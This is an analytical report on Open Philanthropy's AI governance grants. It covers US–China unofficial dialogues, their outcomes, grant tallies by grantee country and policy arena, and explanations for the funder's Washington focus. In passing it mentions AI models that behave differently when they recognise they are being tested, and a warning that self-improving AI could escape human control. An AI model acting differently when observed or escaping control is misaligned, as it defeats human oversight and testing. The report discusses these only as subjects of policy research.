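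The London proposals are probably an easier basis for cooperation than the Beijing red lines, because they mainly address criminals and terrorists, who threaten both governments. The red lines would restrict what the two countries' own companies can build. Even so, the burden of the London proposals would be uneven, because Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. According to the statement, delays matter most for these models.

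The Shanghai statement came out on the sidelines of the 2025 World AI Conference. There is no sign that any government has formally adopted it or any of the other statements. It is also hard to tell how much the statements have changed Chinese thinking, because Chinese leaders hear similar warnings at home. According to aisafetychina's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that self-improving AI could escape human control.

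### What can the two sides safely discuss?

A common worry about these meetings is that participants will give away something valuable. The most detailed attempt to address this is *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Open Philanthropy grantee, which received $828,049 for salaries and other running costs. The paper distinguishes two ways a discussion can leak information.

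The first risk is proliferation, meaning that participants pass on knowledge of how to build AI that is useful for attacks or has both civilian and military uses. The second is unintended disclosure, where they reveal how capable their side's systems are. Disclosure can happen without proliferation. For example, if an American mentions that her company has started testing its models for help with biological weapons, she has explained nothing technical, but her Chinese counterparts may infer that the models are getting close to providing such help. They may act on that inference even if it is wrong.

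Guest and Williams therefore consider a topic low-risk if people can discuss it without unpublished technical details or unpublished information about capabilities. Many topics pass this test:

- lessons from each country's attempts to regulate AI
- which risks need international agreements, and what those might look like
- whether researchers should publish potentially dangerous findings
- how an AI accident could become a catastrophe, using published research
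- how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries

Other topics fail it. A detailed account of how a company protects its models from theft, for instance, would help a thief.

Technical safety research is the difficult case, because many methods that make AI safer also make it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model easier to control, but also more useful as a product and potentially as a weapon. Guest and Williams suggest starting with methods that do less to improve capabilities, such as research on how AI systems with different owners interact. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when interactions between fairly simple trading algorithms disrupted financial markets, as a failure that no single owner could easily have prevented.

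Experts can read published research without flying to Beijing. One reason to meet anyway is that each side can learn that the other shares its fears, which may make it less likely to assume that its rival is reckless. But Guest and Williams acknowledge that many discussions would be more productive with unpublished information, and they don't try to settle how much risk is worth taking. They also don't mention the danger that attending makes people easier targets for spies.

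It is also unclear whether secrecy makes an AI race safer. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which developers take more risks when they know more about their rivals' progress. In a later model, this happens only if a small lead gives a developer a much better chance of winning. Both models rest on strong assumptions, such as treating each developer as a single rational actor, so neither helps much in deciding what to put on an agenda.

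The paper is careful about its limits, but it isn't an outside assessment of the Safe AI Forum, because Oliver Guest and Heide, who now runs the Forum, had already written together about the benefits and risks of such dialogues. Scott Singer, who organises track two talks at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, suggests similar limits on what to share. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he argues that the two countries should compare how they organise attempts to make a model misbehave, but shouldn't share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

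### Research on China

The clearest examples of research funding are two grants to a project led by Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie. In March 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years. In April 2025, it added $443,732 over another two years, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* (2025).

Neither grant description mentions China. The first refers to international AI governance, and the second adds research on leading AI companies. But Sheehan and Singer co-direct Carnegie's China AI Initiative, which relies on Chinese-language sources and fieldwork, so much of the work probably concerns China. The second grant was about a quarter smaller and came a year after the first should have run out. It was made through the open call for proposals that has since closed, so Sheehan will need another way to renew the funding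 when it ends in about April 2027.

This kind of research can make dialogue more useful by showing what the other side wants to talk about. The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. Singer explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the US to lift export controls. He thinks the prospects for dialogue have improved, partly because the Shanghai AI Laboratory has since developed its own tests for extreme risks. An Anthropic co-founder said the lab's results resembled his company's.

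Much more money went to RAND, a large American research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government. Some time after an earlier grant in April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $10.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. He divided the money among several programmes, including a new centre for research on China, technology policy training, and a fund for producing information for policymakers. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) describes a further $2.5 million on the same terms, and mentions other support in July 2024 without giving the amount.

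The funder has not published how much of the $13 million in gifts ($10.5 million and $2.5 million) went to the China centre. Even a fifth would be $2.6 million, more than the Safe AI Forum and Sheehan's project received combined. The grant pages don't list any research that the centre produced, so they don't show what the money bought.

Two other Washington think tanks that Open Philanthropy supports, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also study China. Their grants appear to cover broader work on AI and security, with no separate figure for China. Open Philanthropy has also supported the Oxford China Policy Lab, which is based in Britain but studies US–China relations, so counting grants to the lab as spending on British policy would be misleading.

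Research on China can't simply be counted as part of Open Philanthropy's work outside Washington. A RAND study of Chinese AI might help an American negotiator find common ground or help another official design tighter export controls, but either way its main readers are likely to be in the US government.

### Have unofficial talks worked before?

Supporters of track two talks often cite the Cold War as a precedent. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides to discuss nuclear weapons, and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. The IDAIS statement from Beijing cites the same history. Admirers credit Pugwash with helping make arms-control treaties possible, though the American and Soviet governments had strong reasons of their own to sign them.

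Recent talks between the US and China provide better evidence. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, the two countries' armed forces stopped talking directly. Sarah Beran, the top China official on the US National Security Council at the time, told NPR (*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026) that the US government used track two meetings to float ideas for resuming military talks. Officials then negotiated through formal channels, and the two presidents agreed in 2023 to restart the talks.

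In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, said the agreement was possible only because of years of quiet discussion.

Beran's account is more convincing than Shanahan's. She describes a specific step she saw from inside government, though she is about to lead an organisation that runs track two talks. Shanahan is judging the importance of discussions he took part in, and he can't know that the presidents would have failed to agree without them. Still, both accounts suggest that unofficial channels are most useful when governments already want something and need a discreet way to explore it.

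This also means that a donor may pay for years of meetings before anyone in government needs them. Some of these dialogues do last. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in a track two dialogue on AI and national security. Experts who have known one another that long can presumably speak more frankly than people meeting for the first time in a crisis.

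The main weakness of track two talks is that participants can't commit their governments to anything. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in such talks for another Washington think tank, told NPR that they can gain time and prepare for official contact but can't make up for a lack of leadership. Events in 2024 support his view. In March, by the organisers' account, Chinese officials welcomed the IDAIS red lines, but two months later the Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted to talk about export controls.

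Grantees also take a political risk. Guest and Williams note complaints from American policymakers that the US must make concessions just to get China to talk, and a group that brings the two sides together is an easy target for people who hold that view. The guest list can also become awkward. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement and its chief scientist signed the Venice one, and in January 2025 the US government restricted exports to the company. Chinese participants may face suspicion too. The funder sometimes leaves grants off its lists to protect people who work under hostile governments, so it may have paid for more dialogue than the $1.17 million suggests.

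### The official talks of 2026

Official contact resumed when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to new talks on AI safety. Former US officials argued that such talks would also give Washington useful information about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

In late September, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Their descriptions were almost identical, but the American version called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

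Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese commentator, wrote in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) that the two sides had not agreed on who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report through the incident channel.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed not to launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

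The Shenzhen understanding has the most plausible link to earlier unofficial talks. It extends the idea behind the 2024 nuclear agreement to other major military operations, so if Shanahan is right about the origins of that agreement, unofficial talks on military AI like those he attended deserve a little of the credit for this one. But the Safe AI Forum's statements have mostly concerned loss of control and misuse, and there is no published evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for the military talks.

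The Forum's London statement is closer in subject to the September agreement. In it, the Forum asked the US and China in April to recognise a common threat and share information about AI-enabled attacks, and a month later the two presidents agreed to talk. The timing is consistent with the statement having had some influence, but the governments had more obvious reasons to act. New American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Singer wrote in May that Bessent had warned of large-scale attacks on American banks.

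Wang offers another explanation for the incident channel. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. US forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst realised the report was wrong. CNN revealed this on 18 September, and American and Chinese negotiators met two days later.

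Neither government has connected the incident to the agreement, and Wang's argument relies mainly on the order of events. The incident can't easily explain the dialogue, which the presidents had agreed to in principle four months before CNN's report. It more plausibly explains the channel, because hotlines are meant for misunderstandings like this one.

Crediting the Safe AI Forum with either would require an account like Beran's, from an official who remembered taking an idea from one of its meetings into the negotiations. Such an official may exist and have good reason to keep quiet. For now, the evidence supports at most the claim that the Forum helped some influential scientists and former officials in both countries reach similar views before their governments began to talk.

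Unofficial talks are still useful alongside official ones. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan hoped that the November round would turn into a regular dialogue. He suggested that the two countries compare ways to test models that behave differently when they recognise they are being tested, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Scientists could work on that between official meetings. But Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, stressed at the same event that approval from the top matters a great deal on the Chinese side, and donors can't secure that approval with grants.

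### Talking to China while trying to stay ahead

Open Philanthropy has said that it wants democracies to keep their lead in AI. Whether paying for Americans to discuss AI with Chinese experts conflicts with this depends largely on the subject. Helping both countries stop terrorists from using AI to design a virus, for example, does little to close the gap between them. Bessent reasons similarly about military AI. He wants American companies to stay ahead of China, but he said the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. Singer also supports talks on extreme risks but rejects any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments.

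The conflict arises when a safety method also makes AI more capable. Sharing it might prevent an accident in China that would harm everyone, but it might also help a Chinese company catch up. Whether to share depends partly on the size of the American lead. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with about 15% earlier in the year. The case for sharing safety methods is stronger when the gap is that small, because China has less to learn from American researchers and is more able to cause a catastrophe by itself. Someone whose priority is to stay ahead could draw the opposite conclusion, since even a minor leak might now erase the lead.

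Some of the dialogues' proposals would also restrict the country leading in AI more than its rival. The Beijing statement called for a ban on AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously. Such a ban would first affect the country closest to building one, which at present is probably the United States. If China also complied and inspectors could confirm it, American companies would lose some speed but gain protection against a danger that neither country can contain alone. Without reliable checks, they might give up their lead without gaining that protection. The Venice and Shanghai statements both called for work on verification. A funder that wants both safety and a democratic lead has particular reason to support that work.

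## Did the money move towards Washington after 2022?

In the count below, American organisations' share of the AI governance money fell from about 97% for 2019–2022 to about 69% for 2023–2025. Washington already dominated in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to one new think tank there. Grants to British, European and international groups were tiny then and grew much faster afterwards.

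The claim is more accurate for yearly spending. That think tank spent its early grants over about seven years, so American groups together probably had more than twice as much to spend each year after 2021 as before.

### Rules for the count

The count starts from the list that Muehlhauser published in 2020. It takes the 22 grants that he classed as more than 90% governance, adds later grants for similar work, and applies these rules:

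- Each award counts in full in the year of the award, even if it pays for several years of work.
- Grants for technical safety research, biosecurity or general training on catastrophic risks do not count. This rule excludes a $14 million gift to RAND that Open Philanthropy made for biosecurity.
- An award that appears on both Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' lists counts once, at the latest published amount.
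- A grantee's home is the country where it is based. GovAI is British, even though its early grants passed through other charities.
- A grant's arena is the place whose decisions the funder hoped to affect. If neither the description nor the recipient's usual audience points to one place, the grant goes under "no single government".

Muehlhauser's list gives no amounts, so the tables show the number of grants up to 2018 and the money granted from 2019. The American amounts are too low because they leave out eleven grants from 2020 and some later ones, including AI money for the Institute for Progress. These omissions make the American share look too small both before and after 2022.

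### Who received the American money

The $55 million, granted over five years, launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET planned to track technology in countries of interest to US policymakers, write briefings for them and train people for policy jobs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Another $8 million followed in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a further $38.9 million over three years, which brings the total to $101.9 million.

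CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that if he left, it would have to reconsider its support. He left, but the funder still made the August 2021 grant to CSET under his successor, Dewey Murdick. After Matheny became president of RAND, the funder gave money there too. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records the first grant, $5.5 million in April 2023. Some of the new American money after 2022 therefore went to an organization led by someone the funder had backed since 2019.

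Four more gifts for Matheny to allocate brought RAND's total to $27 million by May 2025, not counting the July 2024 gift, whose size is unpublished. The largest was $10.5 million, which paid partly for a China research centre. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates that gift to October 2023.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received $15.4 million in three grants. The first was $3 million in January 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, and the largest was $11.5 million in April 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received $13.6 million, mostly in two grants. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* describes one, $5.1 million over three years from July 2022, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the other, $8.3 million in June 2025.

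The grants to MIT are harder to classify. Muehlhauser counted a 2020 grant for Neil Thompson's research there, on trends in AI and computing, as almost entirely governance. For consistency, the count here includes later awards for the same programme, $13.3 million in 2022 and $3.6 million in 2025. Someone who regards the research as economics or forecasting would leave them out.

### Sorting by the grantee's home

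| Period | United States | United Kingdom | Elsewhere | US share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| To 2018 | 6 grants | 1 grant | None | 86% of grants |
| 2019–2021 | $102.0m | $3.0m | $0.05m | 97% |
| 2022–2023 | $40.2m | $3.8m | $0.4m | 90% |
| 2024–2025 | $44.8m | $21.2m | $2.8m | 65% |
| 2026 | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure | Unknown |

The increase in grants to the UK went mainly to four recipients. Published awards to GovAI, the Oxford Martin initiative, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Tony Blair Institute totalled $3.0 million in 2023, $9.2 million in 2024 and $11.7 million in 2025. These figures exclude the matching money offered to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which could add as much as $4 million.

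Open Philanthropy had hardly funded work aimed at Brussels or the international bodies before 2022, so it had little funding there to move elsewhere. The only earlier grant in the count aimed at either was at most $50,000 for the World Economic Forum's workshop in 2020. The Berlin think tank's award dates from March 2022, and the awards for the OECD project, the Simon Institute, the Canadian initiative and the EU fellowship came later.

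Dividing the grants at the end of 2022, as the claim does, gives the same answer and shows that it depends heavily on CSET.

| | 2019–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| US grantees, with CSET | $126.2m | $60.8m |
| US grantees, without CSET | $24.3m | $60.8m |
| Grantees outside the US | $3.6m | $27.7m |
| US share, with CSET | 97% | 69% |
| US share, without CSET | 87% | 69% |

The American share fell even without CSET. There is a reasonable case for leaving CSET out, because after one exceptionally large commitment, a funder returning to its usual scale may look as if it is losing interest. With MIT left out as well, the share fell from 76% to 67%, and the missing grants from 2020 would raise the earlier figure.

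The answer is less clear if the supposed shift includes 2022. Organisations outside the US received only $3.0 million from 2019 to 2021. American groups other than CSET would have needed about $9 million in those three years to match their 75% share from 2022 to 2025. Muehlhauser's list shows eleven American grants in 2020, several of them for work by a single author. These grants and any from 2021 probably totalled well under $9 million. On this reading, the American share excluding CSET did rise, mostly because of large awards to MIT, CNAS and RAND.

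### Sorting by the arena

An organisation's address is a poor guide to what its grant was for. In 2021 CNAS, in Washington, received $101,187 for a working group of experts from the US, Russia, China and Europe. The group was to look for ways to prevent military AI from causing a conflict by miscalculation, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. Similarly, Open Philanthropy recommended a $35,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for research at the Oxford Martin initiative.

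| Period | US government | UK | EU | International bodies, China, Australia | No single government | US share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| To 2018 | 3 grants | None | None | None | 4 grants | 43% of grants |
| 2019–2021 | $101.9m | None | None | $0.2m | $3.0m | 97% |
| 2022–2023 | $23.4m | None | $0.4m | $1.4m | $19.3m | 53% |
| 2024–2025 | $24.2m | $5.7m | $0.5m | $4.0m | $34.4m | 35% |

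The Australian money is $580,236 for Good Ancestors, which Open Philanthropy funded to advocate policies there against catastrophic risks.

On this classification the US share falls much further, but half of the money in the final period, 2024–2025, has no clear arena. That half includes all the money for GovAI, the Oxford Martin initiative, MIT and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If all of it served American policy, the US share for the period would be 85%, not 35%. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy makes the biggest difference, because assigning its money alone to the US government would raise the share to 58%.

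GovAI's grants also support more work in Washington than they appear to, because the centre has been expanding its programmes there. Counting half of its 2024–2025 grants as American would raise the US share from 35% to 42%.

It may be fairer to ignore the unassigned money. Of the grants with a clear arena, almost 100% were aimed at the US government in 2019–2021, 93% in 2022–2023 and 70% in 2024–2025. The table by home shows a fall of similar size.

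### When did the money get spent?

Counting awards in the year they were made shows what the funder decided, but it is misleading about what grantees had to spend. CSET announced in 2021 that its funding had passed $100 million, which it expected to last through 2025. Spreading its $101.9 million evenly over 2019 to 2025 gives $14.6 million a year. The comparison below spreads CSET's funding this way and leaves every other award in its original year.

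| Period | US money a year, by award date | US money a year, with CSET spread | US share, with CSET spread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019–2021 | $34.0m | $14.6m | 94% |
| 2022–2023 | $20.1m | $34.7m | 94% |
| 2024–2025 | $22.4m | $36.9m | 76% |

By award date, American groups received less per year after 2021. If CSET's grants are spread over the years they covered, those groups had more than twice as much to spend. CSET was still spending its old grants while RAND, CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy grew with new ones. This may be what many people noticed, and they would have been right that the funder's presence in Washington was growing.

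Even so, the share hardly changed in 2022–2023 and then fell. Spending outside the US rose from about $1 million a year in 2019–2021 to $12 million in 2024–2025. This comparison overstates the increase, because the Oxford Martin grant lasts four years and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's lasts three, so much of their money is for 2026 and later. The American figure for 2024–2025 is overstated in a similar way, because the two largest awards, to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and CNAS, came in the spring and summer of 2025.

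### How mixed and missing grants could change the answer

Some of the largest grants were only partly for governance. Muehlhauser classed OpenAI's $30 million grant in 2017 as between 35% and 90% governance, or $10.5 million to $27 million. That is probably more than all the other American governance grants up to 2018 combined. He classed the Future of Humanity Institute's $12.25 million grant in 2018 as less than 35% governance, so up to $4.3 million of it could count as British governance money. Neither grant affects the comparison from 2019 onwards.

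Later cases do:

- Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a $10 million gift in September 2025 for Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and shares the findings with policymakers. Including it would raise the American share by home in 2024–2025 from 65% to 70%.
- BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that runs courses on AI safety, received $25.6 million in June 2025. The funder files the grant under catastrophic risks in general. Including it would lower the American share to 47%.
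- The funder's 2022 technology policy fellowship cost $2.9 million and covered both AI and biosecurity, as Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* explains. Including all of it as American would change the share for 2022–2023 by less than a percentage point.

BlueDot is the most troublesome of these, because a single grant to this training organisation is larger than all the British grants in the count for 2024–2025. Its students live in many countries, so it would be odd to treat the grant as a sign of new interest in British policy. The grant is a good reason to distrust any conclusion based only on grantees' addresses.

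*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted online in 2024, had similar trouble sorting the funder's database. It divided the AI grants into policy and non-policy, mostly by title, and warned that some were certainly in the wrong group. It classed 68% of that year's $28 million in technical grants as evaluations and benchmarking. Governments use such tests to decide which models are dangerous, so someone else might reasonably count some of that money as governance. It also found that technical funding other than evaluations had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. Part of the change was a shift between kinds of work, though a reader who saw technical grants shrink while RAND and CNAS received millions could easily have concluded that the funder was moving to Washington.

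Missing American grants could narrow the fall in share but are very unlikely to reverse it. American groups would have needed about $900 million to keep their share at 97% in 2023–2025. By mid-2025 the AI programme had given a little over $450 million in total for all purposes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. If CSET is excluded, about $125 million in further American awards would have kept the share at 87%. Missing awards of that size are improbable, because they would equal more than a third of what the main AI fund publicly gave in 2025, but unpublished grants make them impossible to rule out.

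Nobody outside Open Philanthropy knows how large its unpublished grants are, and Manifund does not try to estimate them. They could fund campaigns in Congress, but they could equally fund campaigns in Brussels or partners in China. A few million dollars in either of those places would change the regional comparison far more than the same amount in Washington.

### Staff time and attention

The claim may also be about what the funder's staff focus on. There is little evidence for this, because grant lists do not record staff hours. Trevor Levin covered the EU, among other places, in 2023. He recommended a $6 million gift to RAND in August 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, and the $10 million for Canary a year later. The grants to American organisations that list his name are worth far more than all the funder's published grants for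 EU policy. But a large gift to an established institution can take less work than a small one to a new group, so the sums do not show how he divided his time.

The clearest sign of a change in staffing is Caleb Watney's new team for American policy. It adds people who work only on the US, but it could also leave Muehlhauser's team with more time for other countries. In 2020 Open Philanthropy said that its yearly governance spending varied greatly with how much time staff had and which opportunities they found, so a large shift in a single year, in either direction, is weak evidence of a change in priorities.

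The published figures for 2026 do not show whether money moved towards Washington, because Coefficient Giving has not broken down its governance funding by country. The grants outside the US in this count total $31 million since 2019. Coefficient Giving now gives around $1 billion a year to AI work, so it could match that total in Washington with about 3% of its 2026 AI budget.

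## Why does the funder concentrate on Washington?

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving seems to have published a direct explanation. The funder's leaders and staff have given reasons for particular choices in essays, forum comments and job advertisements, and outsiders have suggested others. The reason that best fits the early grants comes from a 2021 essay that Luke Muehlhauser wrote in a personal capacity, though it appeared two years after the first large grant in Washington. He predicted that policymakers in the US, China and a few other places would make many of the most important decisions about AI.

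The degree of concentration is also uncertain. About 70% by value of the published 2024–2025 grants with a clear target were aimed at the US government. But according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, the governance team directed over $140 million in 2025. That is more than twice the total of published grants clearly for governance in 2024 and 2025 combined. Other donors' money and work on testing AI models may explain part of the gap. The rest could be unpublished American grants, so the true American share may be higher than the published figure, though it could also be lower.

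| Suggested reason | Who has given it | First published | Does it fit the dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few governments will make the key decisions | Muehlhauser, personally | 2021 | Partly; the first big US grant was in 2019 |
| The leading companies are American | Inferred, partly from the same essay | 2021 | Partly, for the same reason |
| US policy opened up after ChatGPT | Muehlhauser, personally | April 2023 | Only for grants from 2023 |
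| European groups do better with European donors | Muehlhauser, then the funder | Late 2024 | Appeared after the EU agreed on the AI Act |
| Foreign grants need legal checks | Inferred; the funder mentions possible delays | No clear date | The rules are older than most of the grants |
| Regulation might do harm | The funder | 2020 | Yes, but it applied to the US too |
| Democracies should stay ahead in AI | The funder | 2025 | Appeared after most of the grants |
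| Staff are too few | The funder | 2020 | Yes, but it affected US work too |
| Staff know other capitals less well | Inferred | No clear date | Plausible for 2023 |
| Press scrutiny | Inferred | No clear date | Mostly came too late |

### Where staff expected the big decisions

Muehlhauser wrote *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) for readers who shared his concern with the very long-term future. He described a possible "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that matter most for how transformative AI turns out. If it came before 2100, he thought it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060. He expected many of those decisions to be made by technology and national security officials in the US, China and a few other jurisdictions, by AI companies with huge computing resources, and perhaps by a few semiconductor firms.

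In his footnotes, Muehlhauser listed the other jurisdictions as the UK, the EU, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, the last three because of their role in making chips. His examples of AI companies were Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all American. Governments can most easily regulate companies based on their own territory, so this is a natural argument for working in Washington, but he didn't make it, and he said he wouldn't argue for his guesses in the essay. Taken literally, his list also supports work in The Hague, Seoul and Tokyo, but no published governance grant appears to be aimed at those governments.

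The essay does show that, well before ChatGPT was released, Open Philanthropy had more to offer people interested in US policy. Muehlhauser pointed readers to career guides for both American and European policy, but he could recommend a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy only for the US.

It is less clear that the same thinking led to the $55 million grant to CSET in January 2019. Muehlhauser may have held these views for years before he wrote them down. But the grant also depended heavily on Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and the chance to back him may have mattered as much as any theory about which governments would be important.

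Explaining the focus on Washington by a wish to keep democracies ahead raises a similar problem with dates. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that it was "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI" over authoritarian countries, but the concern was older. It was behind some of Muehlhauser's doubts about regulation in 2020, and in his 2021 essay he named CSET's work on semiconductor supply chains among the research he had found most informative. Britain and the EU's members are democracies too, so the argument favours Washington only if it depends on American companies keeping their lead. Berger and Oehlsen didn't give this as their reason for funding work there, and the link remains conjecture.

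### The opening after ChatGPT

In April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT, Muehlhauser published twelve policy ideas, all for the United States, that he thought would probably reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He had earlier found it hard to identify policy goals worth pursuing, but he wrote that much had changed since then and that many people were now asking him for ideas. He still thought the US generally over-regulated, but he considered ambitious regulation justified when half the experts on a technology saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

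His ideas included:

- export controls on the most capable models
- licences for developing such models and for assembling large clusters of advanced chips
- safety tests, some of them by independent auditors
- mandatory reporting of certain AI incidents
- a way to cut the power to large computing clusters in an emergency

Muehlhauser stressed that these were his own tentative opinions and that any of the ideas might do more harm than good. His doubts had still narrowed since 2020, when he was unsure whether regulation in either the US or Europe would be good or bad on balance. Nobody at the funder seems to have published a similar list for Brussels or London.

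Some of his ideas suit the US best, because American companies design most of the advanced chips and build many of the leading models. Others would work in any large market, and the EU agreed on similar rules for testing and incidents eight months later. Staff may have had more doubts about European rules, or they may have met more people in Washington who wanted advice, but the funder hasn't said which.

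Payments to Washington grew quickly at about this time. Good Ventures Foundation's US tax return, *Return of Private Foundation*, for the year to June 2023 shows that the foundation paid RAND $26.7 million, though some of this was probably for biosecurity. The total includes a payment of $10.5 million, which appears to be the gift listed on Good Ventures' website under October 2023. If so, the foundation paid it within seven months of ChatGPT's release, earlier than the website suggests.

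The new opening is therefore a good explanation for some of the growth in Washington funding from 2023. It can't explain the $101.9 million for CSET, which Open Philanthropy had fully committed by August 2021. It also doesn't explain why Washington received so much more than other capitals, because the UK and the EU had openings in 2023 too, with the Bletchley summit and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act.

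### Should an American donor pay for European policy work?

The funder has given one reason that applies specifically to groups abroad. Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) that a grant's source matters more in policy work than in, say, delivering services to the poor. Officials may judge a policy group partly by who pays for it. A group working on European policy therefore benefits from recognisably European donors, just as a conservative American group benefits from conservative donors.

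Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that local funders were more appropriate for some types of policy organisation outside the US. He added that other groups might prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's past or present links to AI companies. His team recommended such groups to other philanthropists, who declined most of the recommendations.

This approach can leave a European group with little money from anyone. Coefficient Giving wrote that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. Suppose a Brussels think tank accepts no more than half of its income from Good Ventures. It can then take up to €200,000 from the foundation if it raises €200,000 elsewhere, and nothing if it raises nothing. If few donors in its city are interested, the think tank will stay small, however highly the funder rates its work.

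The concern is reasonable, and it fits Talos Network's trouble placing some fellows and the matching offer to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. But Muehlhauser's comment and the 2025 essay came at least ten months after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, so they are weak evidence of why Open Philanthropy spent so little in Brussels before then.

The funder has also paid for European policy work in other fields. Good Ventures' return lists $1.95 million for Dezernat Zukunft, a Berlin think tank working on EU macroeconomic policy, in the year to June 2023. That is nearly twice the total of Open Philanthropy's published grants for AI policy work in the EU. In June 2021, Good Ventures granted $2.6 million to Compassion in World Farming, a British charity, for a campaign to end the use of cages on European farms.

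AI may be a more sensitive subject for a donor who made his fortune at Facebook and whose foundation once gave $30 million to OpenAI. But the funder clearly had no general rule against being a large American donor to European policy groups. Its published argument was about what would help particular groups, and it did not apply that argument everywhere, since it supplied most of the Talos fellowship's budget and became GovAI's largest donor.

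The same 2025 essay mentions grants that Good Ventures chooses not to make, but its only example is some conservative groups working on AI policy, so it doesn't show that these choices explain the focus on Washington over Europe.

### Legal checks on foreign grants

Good Ventures is a private foundation, so US law requires it to take extra steps before giving to most charities abroad. If the IRS, the US tax authority, has already recognised a foreign organisation as a public charity, the foundation needs little more than proof of that status and of the payment. Otherwise it has two options.

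One is an equivalency determination, a finding that the foreign body is equivalent to a US public charity. The foundation collects the organisation's founding documents, a description of its activities and, in most cases, detailed financial records, all translated into English. Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility* also lists evidence of the organisation's limits on lobbying and political campaigning, which could be awkward for a group that mainly works to change a law. A lawyer, accountant or other qualified tax adviser then gives a written opinion, which the foundation can generally rely on for two tax years. Farella Braun + Martel's *Final Regulations Provide Guidance for Private Foundations Making Foreign Grants* explains that a sworn statement from the grantee has not been enough since new rules came out in 2015.

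The other option is expenditure responsibility, which means closely supervising how the grant is spent. The foundation investigates the grantee before paying and signs an agreement that limits the money to a stated charitable purpose. The grantee keeps the money in a separate account and reports on how it spends it, and the foundation reports to the IRS. If a foundation does neither, it owes tax on the grant, as does any manager who knowingly and wilfully approved the payment. The foundation must also try to get the money back.

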